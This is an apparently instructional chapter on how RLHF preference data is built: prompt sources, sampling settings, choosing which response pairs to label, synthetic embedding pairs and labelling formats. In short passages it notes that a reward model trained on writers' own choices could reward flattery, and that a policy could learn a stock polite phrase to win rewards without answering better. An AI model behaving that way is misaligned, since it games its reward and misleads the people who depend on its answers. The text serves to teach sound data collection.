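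Stiennon and colleagues used a single task, summarizing a Reddit post, so they did not have to guess the intention behind each prompt. They started with about three million posts that included summaries by their writers. They removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, along with comments on other posts, posts from forums that a general reader would not understand, and follow-ups with titles beginning "Edit" or "Update". They also excluded posts longer than 512 tokens and posts on some topics, such as suicide and graphic sex. They used the remaining 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning.

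For supervised fine-tuning, they also removed posts whose summaries were very profane, shorter than 24 tokens, or longer than 48. They kept the range narrow to separate the effect of a summary's length from its quality. The final dataset had 123,169 posts.

About two thirds of these posts concerned relationships, and more than half came from a single forum. The researchers worried that this would make their models too specialized. Despite the narrow pool, the trained policy also summarized news articles well without any training on them. Both tasks were summarization, however, so the result is little evidence of how such a reward model would score a poem or code.

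### Live conversations

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers write the prompts while talking to the model. The worker typed a message, read two replies, chose one and continued the conversation with it. Each conversation produced about four comparisons on average. The prompt for each comparison was the whole conversation up to that point, including the replies the worker had chosen.

For the first dataset, workers made 44,000 comparisons while asking for help and 42,000 while trying to provoke harmful replies. For the second, they made 52,000 comparisons while asking for help and 2,000 while trying to provoke harmful replies. An early reward model had picked each reply in this second dataset as the best of several, usually 16. The third dataset has 22,000 comparisons, all from requests for help, with replies from policies that the researchers retrained about once a week. The three datasets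 contain 162,000 comparisons from roughly 40,000 conversations.

In this design, the workers' choices shape the later prompts. Workers who wanted help continued from the better reply, so their conversations tended to improve, while workers trying to provoke the model continued from the more harmful reply, so theirs got worse. The later prompts in the dataset from the second group therefore mostly show an assistant that has already misbehaved. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise other researchers to have workers mostly continue from the better reply.

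A worker who writes the prompt knows what it means, which solves the problem the InstructGPT labellers had. But Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman with the question, asks whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the replies. Someone who has just stated an opinion may prefer the reply that agrees with it, and a reward model trained on such choices would reward flattery. Splitting the two jobs would make live conversation impractical, because a second person would have to judge every reply before the first could continue.

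Early in the project, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues decided which workers to keep by reading their conversations for variety and sophistication, without checking whether they agreed with the workers' choices. They assumed that people who wrote interesting conversations would also judge replies well. They also discouraged repetition, which they suspect led experienced workers to more esoteric subjects.

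### Chat logs and synthetic prompts

Companies with popular assistants have a very large supply of user requests. According to Lambert, many products show a user two responses during everyday use and record which one the user picks, though some companies use these choices only to evaluate models. Outside researchers depend on public conversations. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) drew some of the data for their reward and policy models from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

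Chat logs contain real requests in people's own words, with their spelling mistakes and missing context. Public collections are biased because people are more likely to post a funny or impressive conversation than one about reformatting a table. Consent is also incomplete, since a user may agree to share a conversation that mentions a colleague's medical problem without the colleague's consent.

Language models can also write prompts, which is cheap and doesn't expose customer data, but the prompts can be repetitive. *GenQA* (2024) measured this repetition by generating 3,000 questions with each of several instructions. A second network turned the first two sentences of each question into a vector of 384 numbers, and the researchers found each question's most similar neighbour by cosine similarity, which is 1 for exact duplicates. Repeatedly asking for a question with the same fixed instruction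 produced many duplicates and near-duplicates. Questions varied most when the instructions had the model list possible topics first and then write about one of them. However, questions with different wording can still cover the same narrow range of needs, and similarity scores can't be used to identify which needs are missing.

Another method adds a requirement to an existing prompt. In Lambert's example, a request for a short poem about a goldfish becomes a request for one in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check whether a response meets this requirement, so the developer also gets a label with little extra work.

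People still write prompts for the harder cases. Lambert reports that, apart from preference data, companies that buy human work now mainly want tasks at the limit of what models can do and prompts, which determine the mix of topics in training.

### Choosing prompts from the pool

The simplest rule is to draw prompts uniformly, so that each has the same chance of selection. The sample then has about the same mix of tasks as the pool. Out of 1,000 prompts drawn from the InstructGPT pool, about 456 would be generation tasks and 19 would be extraction tasks, which is very few if extraction is important to the developer.

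A balanced sample takes the same number from each category, which here would be 100. That gives rare requests far more weight than users give them, and the reward model has fewer examples of what people ask for most. Between these extremes, a developer can raise each category's share to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and rescale the results to add up to 1:

$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}$$

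Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives uniform sampling, and $\alpha = 0$ gives every category the same share. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the 1,000 prompts would include about 242 generation tasks and 49 extraction tasks.

How well balancing works depends on the categories. *Baichuan 2* (2023), a report on a family of Chinese language models, describes a system with 6 broad categories, 30 narrower ones and more than 200 at the finest level. The developers wanted the categories to cover everything users might need, with enough variety within each for the reward model to generalise. Ten categories would be too coarse for this, because all 100 generation tasks in a balanced sample could be requests for advertisements.

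### Selecting for difficulty or uncertainty

Some prompts teach a reward model very little. If every response to "What is the capital of France?" is a correct one-word answer, a labeller has nothing to choose between. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selects prompts by how much the preferences between sampled responses vary, as an existing reward model estimates them:

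$$\text{PVar}(x) = \text{Var}_{y,y'}\left[\sigma\left(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$, the logistic function, gives the estimated probability that the first response wins. If four responses all have a reward of 1, every probability is 0.5 and the variance is 0. If two have a reward of 2 and two have −2, the probabilities are 0.98, 0.5 or 0.02, depending on the pair, and the variance is about 0.15.

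The researchers took the 10% of prompts with the highest variance and trained a language model on the human-labelled pairs for those prompts. It outperformed a model trained on all the pairs. The full-data model performed best after about 64% of the data, more than six times the amount in the selected set. In other tests, they compared selecting prompts by variance with selecting them by the gap between rewards, using reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Selecting by variance worked better, and its advantage was largest with the least reliable reward model.

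These experiments measured the quality of policies trained on the preferences, so they don't show that a reward model would benefit equally. The rule will also discard a prompt that exposes a real fault if all of the model's responses share that fault, because their rewards will be similar and the variance low. For example, all the responses might accept that eating socks after meditation is important.

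Weighting by uncertainty uses disagreement between reward models. A developer trains several reward models on the same data with different random seeds, has each one score two responses to a new prompt, and compares the score differences across models. Suppose three reward models give differences of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.1 for one prompt and 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2 for another. The models rank the responses to the first prompt differently, so a label for that prompt is likely to be more useful than one for the second.

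This is a form of active learning, in which the current model helps decide what to label next. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists several uses of it in collecting preferences, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) applies it to choosing pairs of responses. The survey also lists methods that select a diverse batch, since the 100 most uncertain prompts could otherwise be versions of the same question. Reward models may also disagree about ambiguous prompts because people do, in which case more labels won't resolve the disagreement.

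*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a starting set hardly improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. The curation covered responses and labels as well as prompts, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from better prompts.

### Keeping test prompts out

Developers also need to remove training prompts that appear in the tests they plan to use. Otherwise a reward model may do well on a test because it has already learned which responses to those prompts are good. Hou and colleagues, for example, trained and tested on mathematics problems from a collection called MATH, so their test is fair only if the training and test problems don't overlap.

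The usual check for test prompts in the training data looks for long runs of words shared by a training prompt and a test prompt. It misses translations and paraphrases. Comparing vectors, as *GenQA* did to find near-duplicates, catches more of them, but two different algebra problems may also have very similar vectors. Lowering the similarity threshold therefore removes more copies but also more legitimate training prompts. Chat logs need particular care, because people often paste well-known test questions into chatbots to see how well they answer.

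### More prompts or more responses

Labelling is expensive enough that it matters whether the budget goes to more prompts or to more responses per prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators, who spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At those rates, $10,000 buys between 14,000 and 100,000 labelled pairs.

A simple calculation from survey statistics shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a developer samples $n$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, and wants to estimate some average over all prompts and responses. Let $\sigma_p^2$ be the variance between prompts and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between responses to the same prompt. The variance of the estimate is:

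$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nK}$$

More prompts reduce both terms, while more responses per prompt reduce only the second. If the budget fixes the total number of responses, $nK$, and new prompts cost nothing, the second term stays the same however the developer divides the budget. It is then best to use as many prompts as possible and the fewest responses per prompt, which is two for preference data.

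New prompts do cost something, though. If each prompt costs $c_p$ and each response $c_r$, the number of responses per prompt that gives the smallest variance for the money is:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_p^2} \cdot \frac{c_p}{c_r}}$$

Suppose responses to one prompt vary four times as much as prompts do. If a contractor needs eight minutes to write a prompt and a labeller needs two minutes for each response, the best number of responses per prompt is $\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 4$. If the prompts come from a chat log and take only half a minute each to check, the formula gives $\sqrt{4 \times 0.25} = 1$, and the developer should use the minimum of two. Prompts that take longer to write or check should therefore get more responses each.

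*Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) derives a rule for supervised training that depends on the same two ratios. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) studies the responses that a policy generates during reinforcement learning. When every response takes the same amount of compute, its analysis strongly favours more prompts over more responses per prompt. But a language model only has to process a prompt once, and can reuse that work for every response to it. When the analysis includes this, the best number of responses per prompt grows with the 2/3 power of the ratio of the compute needed to process a prompt to the compute needed to generate a response. If that ratio becomes eight times larger, the best number of responses becomes four times larger.

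None of these formulas was designed for rankings, where the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of responses. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses contain much less information than 36 pairs from separate prompts, because each response appears in eight of them. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons within a ranking are highly correlated.

Hou and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on reward models, training on a mixture of about 40% chat, 30% mathematics and 30% code. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of several responses. For a fixed training set size, using more prompts improved the reward model more than using more responses per prompt. They recommend collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model. The test used mathematics problems with known answers, for which a program can label any number of responses, so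 the result may not carry over to open-ended requests that people have to judge.

The same researchers recommend training the policy on a moderate number of good prompts, with four or eight responses each. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of responses per prompt from one to four. With 16, performance on AlignBench, a test of general conversation, fell noticeably. They generated more text in total when they sampled more responses, so the comparison did not hold compute fixed.

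The same caution applies to *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), which trained language models on pairs of the best and worst responses to each prompt. Sampling five responses per prompt instead of two raised a Llama model's length-corrected win rate from 31.9% to 45.2%. Reward models scored the responses, so the extra ones needed computing time but no human labels. If people had judged them, the same money could have paid for more than twice as many prompts with two responses each.

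## How candidate responses are generated for each prompt

To make a preference pair, a developer needs two different responses to the same prompt. The developer can run the same language model twice and rely on random sampling to make the responses differ. The temperature and top-p settings control how much they differ. The developer can also collect responses from several models, and many datasets combine both methods.

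### Drawing one token at a time

The language model's score for each possible next token is called a logit. The program divides each logit $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ and turns the results into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is answering the earlier request for ideas to regain enthusiasm for a career, and only three tokens can begin the first idea. "Ask" has a logit of 2, "Mentor" has 1 and "Quit" has 0.

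| Temperature | "Ask" | "Mentor" | "Quit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of 1, the odds of "Ask" against "Mentor" are 2.7 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, giving 7.4 to 1, and doubling it takes their square root, giving 1.6 to 1. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most likely token, so every run gives the same response.

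Top-p removes unlikely tokens. The program keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, drops the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, "Ask" and "Mentor" have a combined probability of 91%, so the program drops "Quit" and the other two get 73% and 27%. At a temperature of 2, their combined probability is only 81%, so all three tokens stay. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, most of them absurd in any given place. If the absurd ones have a combined probability of 2% at each step, a 200-token response has a 98% chance of containing at least one.

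Small differences at each step add up over a whole response. If a response involves ten choices like the one in the table, the chance that two responses make the same choice all ten times is about 7% at a temperature of 0.5, but only 0.1% at a temperature of 1.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, drew eight responses to each prompt with a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 when they wanted many candidate summaries of the same post. For their final comparisons with human-written summaries, they used a temperature of 0 because it gave better summaries than higher temperatures or top-p sampling. Sampling for variety therefore lowered quality somewhat, but this matters less in preference data, where a worse response can still be the rejected one in a pair.

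### How different the responses should be

Suppose a developer trains only the reward head, on top of a frozen network. Training on one pair then changes the head's weights in proportion to:

$$(1-p)\left(h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

Here the two $h$ are the final vectors of the responses, and $p$ is now the probability that the reward model already gives to the labeller's choice. If the responses are identical, their vectors are too, and training on the pair changes nothing, whichever response the labeller picks. If the responses differ only in that one says "colleague" and the other says "co-worker", the change is tiny and the label is close to random.

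Labels get noisier as responses get more alike. In Stiennon et al., two researchers comparing summaries agreed about 65% of the time (guessing would give 50%) when both summaries were sampled at high temperature from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning, and about 80% of the time when one came from a supervised model and the other from the person who wrote the post.

Pairs that are far apart in quality have reliable labels, but the reward model soon ranks them correctly. Once the probability $p$ it assigns to the preferred response reaches 0.98, a pair changes the model 25 times less than it would at 0.5. Comparing five concrete career suggestions with a list of well-paid jobs trains the reward model to give higher scores to responses that answer the question. Once the policy always answers the question, the reward model has to distinguish good suggestions from mediocre ones,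 but its training data contains no such comparisons.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on rewards based on written criteria, makes it possible to calculate how much the finer distinctions matter. Rank the initial model's responses to a prompt by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The reward model ranks them too, and $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true rank of the response that it places at rank $u$. If training finds the ideal balance between this rank and the KL penalty, the trained policy beats the initial model with a probability of:

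$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)}$$

The weight $e^{u/\beta}$ grows quickly with rank, so mistakes about the best responses lower the win rate much more than mistakes about the worst. With $\beta = 0.1$, a perfect reward model gives a win rate of 90%. Reversing the order of the worse half of the responses lowers this by only 0.2 percentage points, while reversing the better half lowers it to 60%.

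This is an argument for collecting most labels on pairs of good responses. Poor responses still have some use, because a reward model that was never trained on gibberish might give it a high score.

A higher temperature makes responses more varied, partly by adding mistakes. Developers can also train a model to give more varied responses. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, had a model write several solutions to a problem and then combine them into one answer. Because ordinary sampling often gave redundant solutions, they trained the model to maximise the chance that at least one solution in a group is correct, which favours trying different approaches. They weren't collecting preferences, but the same training might help produce pairs of responses worth comparing.

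### Which models write the responses

In the career example, one fine-tuned model wrote all four responses. Real datasets usually include responses from more varied sources. Stiennon and colleagues trained their first reward model on 10,790 comparisons. Of these, 5,404 paired a model's summary with the one the Reddit user had written, and the other 5,386 paired two summaries from the same supervised model.

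They then added summaries from newer and larger supervised models, from policies trained on earlier reward models, and from best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ samples from a supervised model, with $N$ between 8 and 512. They trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The table totals their published counts by type of source. A pair can appear in more than one column, and the last two figures in the bottom row are approximate.

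| Reward model | Comparisons | With a human-written summary | With a best-of-N summary | With a reinforcement-learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 5,404 (50%) | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 41,914 | 21,033 (50%) | 4,192 (10%) | 0 |
| Third | 47,145 | 23,689 (50%) | 7,685 (16%) | 2,599 (6%) |
| Fourth | 64,832 | 28,242 (44%) | 12,000 (18%) | 14,700 (23%) |

Most of the comparisons in the last column of the bottom row, about 8,700, are between two summaries from the same policy. The researchers agreed with each other least on these pairs. The first two reward models were not trained on any summaries from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

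The researchers write that they "didn't have a systematic plan for which policies to sample from" and chose what seemed best at the time. They think a simpler and more systematic approach could probably reproduce their results. Most batches also included comparisons of the supervised model's summaries with human-written ones, so that the researchers could check whether labellers' standards were changing over the months. The share of these comparisons that each side won stayed about the same.

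For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues likewise combined mostly supervised models with some PPO policies.

Later projects planned the mix in advance. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had labellers write a prompt and choose between two responses, sampled from different variants of the model at different temperatures. This makes near-duplicates unlikely even if each variant's own responses tend to be similar. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), a public dataset, four models from a pool of 17 respond to each prompt, and GPT-4 rates the responses. The models range from weak to strong, so the responses vary widely in quality and style. *Tülu 3* (2024) combines responses from a pool of other models with those from the developers' own fine-tuned model.

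If one model in a mixed pool wins most of its comparisons and usually opens with the same polite phrase, the reward model can lower its loss by rewarding the phrase. The policy can then learn to use the phrase without giving better responses. Pairs from a single model are less likely to have this problem, because both responses share the model's habits.

### The policy's own responses or other models'

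Responses are on-policy if they come from the policy currently in training, and off-policy if they come from anywhere else, such as other models, human writers or older versions of the policy.

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the policy's responses, so it most needs to judge those correctly. If the policy often invents quotations and no other model in the data does, off-policy pairs can't train the reward model to penalise invented quotations. They may also use up labels on faults the policy never makes.

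Developers can reuse off-policy responses for the next policy, whereas on-policy responses go out of date as the policy changes. Off-policy responses can also give the reward model examples of excellent answers, which a policy rarely produces while it is still weak.

Recent experiments mostly favour having some on-policy data. In *Chasing the Tail*, adding 5,000 off-policy responses to about 5,000 on-policy ones didn't help a standard reward model guide the current policy. The paper calls off-policy data inefficient for this purpose rather than useless, citing other researchers' reward models that were trained successfully on up to 20 million off-policy examples. Specialised fields such as healthcare rarely have that much data.

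Off-policy responses were much more useful in the paper's own method, which scores a response against a list of written criteria. A language model compares two excellent responses, often from other models, and revises the criteria until they distinguish the two. The revised criteria can apply to any response. A scalar reward model, however, must learn from many examples what makes one response better, and it may learn features that don't occur in the policy's writing.

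Aggarwal and colleagues trained an LLM judge with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then used its comparisons of several responses as the reward for a policy. A judge trained on the policy's own responses (on-policy data) worked better than judges trained on other responses. It also worked better than several judges that were only prompted, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B. These judges reason in words before they answer, so the advantage of on-policy data may differ in size for a scalar reward model.

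*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measured the accuracy of several reward models on responses from the initial policy, Pythia-2.8B, and separately on *UltraFeedback* responses. It also measured reward variance, which is how much a reward model's scores vary across the policy's responses to the same prompt. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model that had low reward variance produced a worse policy than training with less accurate reward models.

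The policy learns from how far each response's reward is from the average. Suppose a reward model orders three responses correctly but scores them 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99. Subtracting the average leaves multipliers of 0.01, 0 and −0.01, so the policy hardly changes. A reward model that scores them 2, −1 and −0.5 has the last two in the wrong order but still pushes the policy strongly towards the best one. The variance of the rewards depends on which policy writes the responses, so a test on other models' responses can't measure it.

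*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, classifies whole reward models as on-policy or off-policy and recommends considering this as well as the benchmark score. Eight strong on-policy reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, but the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The lowest-scoring reward model produced the best of these policies, although the policies' scores were close enough that this could be chance.

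### Choosing which pairs to label

Eight responses to a prompt make 28 possible pairs, and generating the responses usually costs far less than having people label the pairs. The simplest way to choose which pairs to label is at random. This needs no existing reward model and keeps the mix of pairs the same as in the pool, but it uses many labels on pairs where the better response is already obvious.

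A developer who has an early reward model can choose which pairs of responses to label by the gap between the model's two scores. Pairs with large gaps get reliable labels, but the model learns little from them. Choosing the pairs with the smallest gaps is called uncertainty sampling, because the reward model gives each response close to a 50% chance of winning. However, two identical responses have a gap of 0, so this method selects duplicates first unless the developer has removed them.

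Optimal design, a method from statistics, also considers how precisely the data determine each gap. Zhao and Jun represent each pair by a vector $z$, the difference between the two responses' embeddings (vectors computed by a language model). The estimated gap is $z^\top\hat\theta$, where $\hat\theta$ contains the reward head's weights. The estimate's margin of error is $D(z)$. One form of optimal design, used by the earlier method APO, picks the pair with the largest margin of error. Another, D-optimal design, picks the pair that most reduces the overall uncertainty about the weights.

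Zhao and Jun argue that a large margin doesn't matter if the reward model already knows which response is better. They choose the pair with the most remaining uncertainty, which is how far its margin of error extends past a gap of 0:

$$\text{RU}(z) = D(z) - \left|z^\top\hat\theta\right|$$

Consider three pairs with made-up numbers:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Plausible range | Remaining uncertainty |
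|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 |

APO would choose A, although its whole range is above 0, so another label would be unlikely to change the order. Uncertainty sampling would choose C, where the gap is so small that getting the order wrong would hardly matter. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses B. Their rule also avoids duplicate responses, because the margin of error shrinks as $z$ gets shorter and is 0 when the responses are identical.

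The saving can be large in theory. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small gap $\epsilon$ and the rest have gaps of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, picking the largest margin needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to get every order right, because it keeps labelling all the pairs until the hardest one is settled. Their rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 10,000 labels against 200.

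A second algorithm has a stronger guarantee. It plans each round of labelling to reduce the largest ratio of uncertainty to gap, and drops a pair once its order is clear. The number of labels it needs depends on how hard the particular set of pairs is, rather than on the worst possible set. The guarantee doesn't cover labels whose selection depended on earlier labels, so labellers have to judge all the chosen pairs again at the end. A practical version reuses the existing labels instead.

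Zhao and Jun tested the simple rule on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons by Bai and colleagues. They trained only a linear reward head on a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and revealed the existing labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection, uncertainty sampling, APO, D-optimal design and selective sampling. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, which they attribute to its not using the labels. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up.

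In a second test, the trained reward heads chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the choices. Zhao and Jun report their method's improvement over each other method as a share of that method's gain over random picks. If random picks score 1.0, a baseline scores 1.5 and their method scores 1.6, the improvement is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. Their method scored higher than all five others under both models at each of three labelling budgets, but some confidence intervals included 0. The advantage was smallest over D-optimal design.

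A third test, with artificial data, shows how uncertainty sampling can fail. The researchers created 60 pairs with large gaps and 40 with small ones, and the 40 differed from each other in very few ways. Uncertainty sampling selected those 40 for labeling, so the labels provided little information about the other 60. Even after 20,000 labels, it had determined the order of far fewer pairs than the other methods, among which the researchers' second algorithm did best.

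These results come from a frozen network, so they may not carry over fully to ordinary reward modelling. The Bai data also contain one fixed label per pair. In a live project, this rule would often select pairs on which people disagree, and labellers would probably take longer over them. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the policy trained on it.

### Making pairs without writing text

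If the reward head takes only a vector as input, a developer can create new training pairs by creating new vectors. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) does this with a method called LENS, which generates no text and needs no new labels.

LENS first runs each labelled response through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeps the final vector. A small network called a variational autoencoder then learns to compress each vector to a point described by 16 numbers and to reconstruct the original vector from it. An extra term in its training pushes the points for chosen and rejected responses apart. To make new examples, the program adds random noise $\eta$ to a point $v$ and reconstructs a vector from the result:

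$$\hat e = g(v + \eta)$$

Here $g$ is the part of the network that does the reconstruction. The program keeps the most plausible synthetic vectors, and each one inherits the chosen or rejected label of the response it came from. The program then pairs chosen vectors with rejected ones, using both original and synthetic vectors, and trains a small reward head on all the pairs.

The inherited labels are right only if the noise is small enough. Tao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the true gap between two synthetic vectors is at least the original gap minus two errors. One error comes from imperfect reconstruction, and the other is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{16}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With their preferred noise variance of 0.01, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $\sigma\sqrt{16}$ is 0.4. The order could still reverse if the original gap was small.

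The researchers started with 1,000 labelled pairs and enlarged the dataset by up to eight times. To test each reward model, they used it to select the best of 16 responses to each prompt. A stronger reward model then scored the selected responses on its own scale. In the comparison method, the language model generated new responses and another reward model ranked them.

| Method | Data | Original pairs only | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
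|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text, small head | Helpful and harmless | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.73 |
| New text, whole network trained | Helpful and harmless | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| LENS, small head | Helpful and harmless | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 |
| New text, small head | Reddit summaries | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| New text, whole network trained | Reddit summaries | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.23 |
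| LENS, small head | Reddit summaries | 0.78 | 1.25 | 1.44 | 1.48 |

In the fairest comparison, where both methods use a small head and only the added data differ, LENS was better at every size. For the eightfold dataset, it took 0.4 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5.2 for the other method, mostly because its generator has half a million parameters instead of eight billion. The structure that the autoencoder learns seems essential. Adding noise directly to the language model's vectors barely helped, and drawing new vectors from a simple bell-curve distribution lowered the score on the helpful and harmless data from 1.43 to 0.94.

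The same experiments also tested how different the responses in a pair should be. With a noise variance of 0.001, the synthetic vectors were nearly copies of the originals and the score was 1.63. It rose to 1.96 with a variance of 0.01 and fell to 1.51 with a variance of 1, when the labels were no longer reliable. Pushing the chosen and rejected points too far apart also lowered the score, probably because the pairs were too easy.

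Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on responses that the reward models had selected. 61% of the time, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on LENS's selections to one trained on the selections of a reward model that had learned from new text. No people judged any of these results. Nobody can check a synthetic vector's label by reading the vector, and there may be no text that would produce it. The vectors also stay close to the original responses, so if none of the 1,000 labelled pairs involves invented quotations, LENS is unlikely to teach the reward model to penalise them.

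## How the responses are ranked

A labeller, which can be a person or a language model, judges which of several responses to a prompt are better. The labels depend on what the labeller sees, which qualities it is told to prioritize, and which answers it can choose from.

### The labelling task

Stiennon and colleagues had labellers read each of two summaries and write down what it seemed to mean before seeing the Reddit post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story might not notice. The labellers then compared the two summaries and recorded on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better.

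The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style), with more weight on those near the top of the list. They gave no rule for trading one quality against another, and labellers learned how to do so through practice and feedback. In a paid trial, new labellers judged a shared set of summaries, and for some judgements they saw the researchers' choice and reasons immediately afterwards. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After the trial, 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and discuss difficult cases.

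Ouyang and colleagues put all the responses to a prompt into one task. The labeller first graded each response separately on the form described earlier, then sorted the responses into columns from best to worst. The researchers encouraged ties, with responses of similar quality placed in the same column. The labeller could also skip the prompt.

The labellers' instructions changed during the project. When ranking responses for the reward model's training data, labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If a user asked for a persuasive advertisement for a fake cure, a well-written advertisement could rank above a refusal under the first instructions and below it under the second.

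For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) told labellers to prioritise following the instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. Labellers were to choose "slightly better" only if the responses were equal on the first two. If only one response was correct, they were to rate it "much better". If the responses seemed otherwise equal, they had to prefer the shorter one, which works against the common habit of rewarding length.

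| Project | Responses per task | Answer | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | Nine-point confidence scale | Allowed |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 4 to 9 | Full ranking | Encouraged |
| Bai and colleagues | 2 | Eight-point scale | Not possible |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 | Three strengths in each direction | Only "neither is valid" |

As Lambert notes, a scale with an even number of points has no middle, so the labeller has to choose a side. Wang and colleagues used such a scale to make labellers look harder for small differences. Ties still occurred, because several people labelled each pair and for 22% of the pairs their answers averaged out to about zero. The researchers left those pairs out of training.

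Many projects also discard the strength of the preference. Bai and colleagues collected preferences on an eight-level scale but, according to Lambert, reduced each one to a chosen and a rejected response before training the reward model.

### From a ranking to pairs

A ranking of $K$ responses contains one comparison for every possible pair. Each response can be paired with $K-1$ others, and this counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is:

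$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Ouyang and colleagues had 33,207 training prompts for their reward model. Four responses to a prompt form 6 pairs, which would give 199,242 pairs across all prompts, while nine responses form 36 pairs, which would give 1,195,452. The actual number is between these totals, minus any tied pairs, which have no winner to learn from.

Ranking nine responses saves work because the labeller doesn't have to compare all 36 pairs. The responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so 19 well-chosen comparisons could in principle be enough to find the right order ($\log_2 362{,}880 \approx 18.5$). The other 17 follow from these. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking puts A above C without anyone comparing them. A ranking also rules out contradictions that separate comparisons allow, such as C beating A.

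However, one ranking mistake can make several pairs wrong. If a labeller overlooks an invented fact and ranks the worst of nine responses first, all eight pairs that include that response are wrong. This is one reason to train on all the pairs from a prompt together, which the next section explains.

### Ranking or rating

The usual argument for ranking, as mentioned earlier, is that people use scales differently. Suppose a strict labeller subtracts a point from every response's true quality and a lenient one adds a point. A response of quality 4 gets a 3 from the strict labeller, and a response of quality 3 gets a 4 from the lenient one, so the worse response appears to be better. If the same person judges both, the habit cancels out:

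$$(q_1 + a) - (q_2 + a) = q_1 - q_2$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the true qualities and $a$ is the labeller's habitual strictness or leniency. Because $a$ cancels out, there is good reason to have the same person judge both responses. But $a$ also cancels out when one person gives two ratings, so this is not a reason to require a ranking.

For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each person rated both responses to a prompt, one after the other. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by much the same team, adds the preferences that labellers gave after rating the responses, which allows a direct comparison of ratings and preferences.

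The ratings and preferences mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of the preference. But the preferences capture some differences that the five possible scores miss. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, labellers still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

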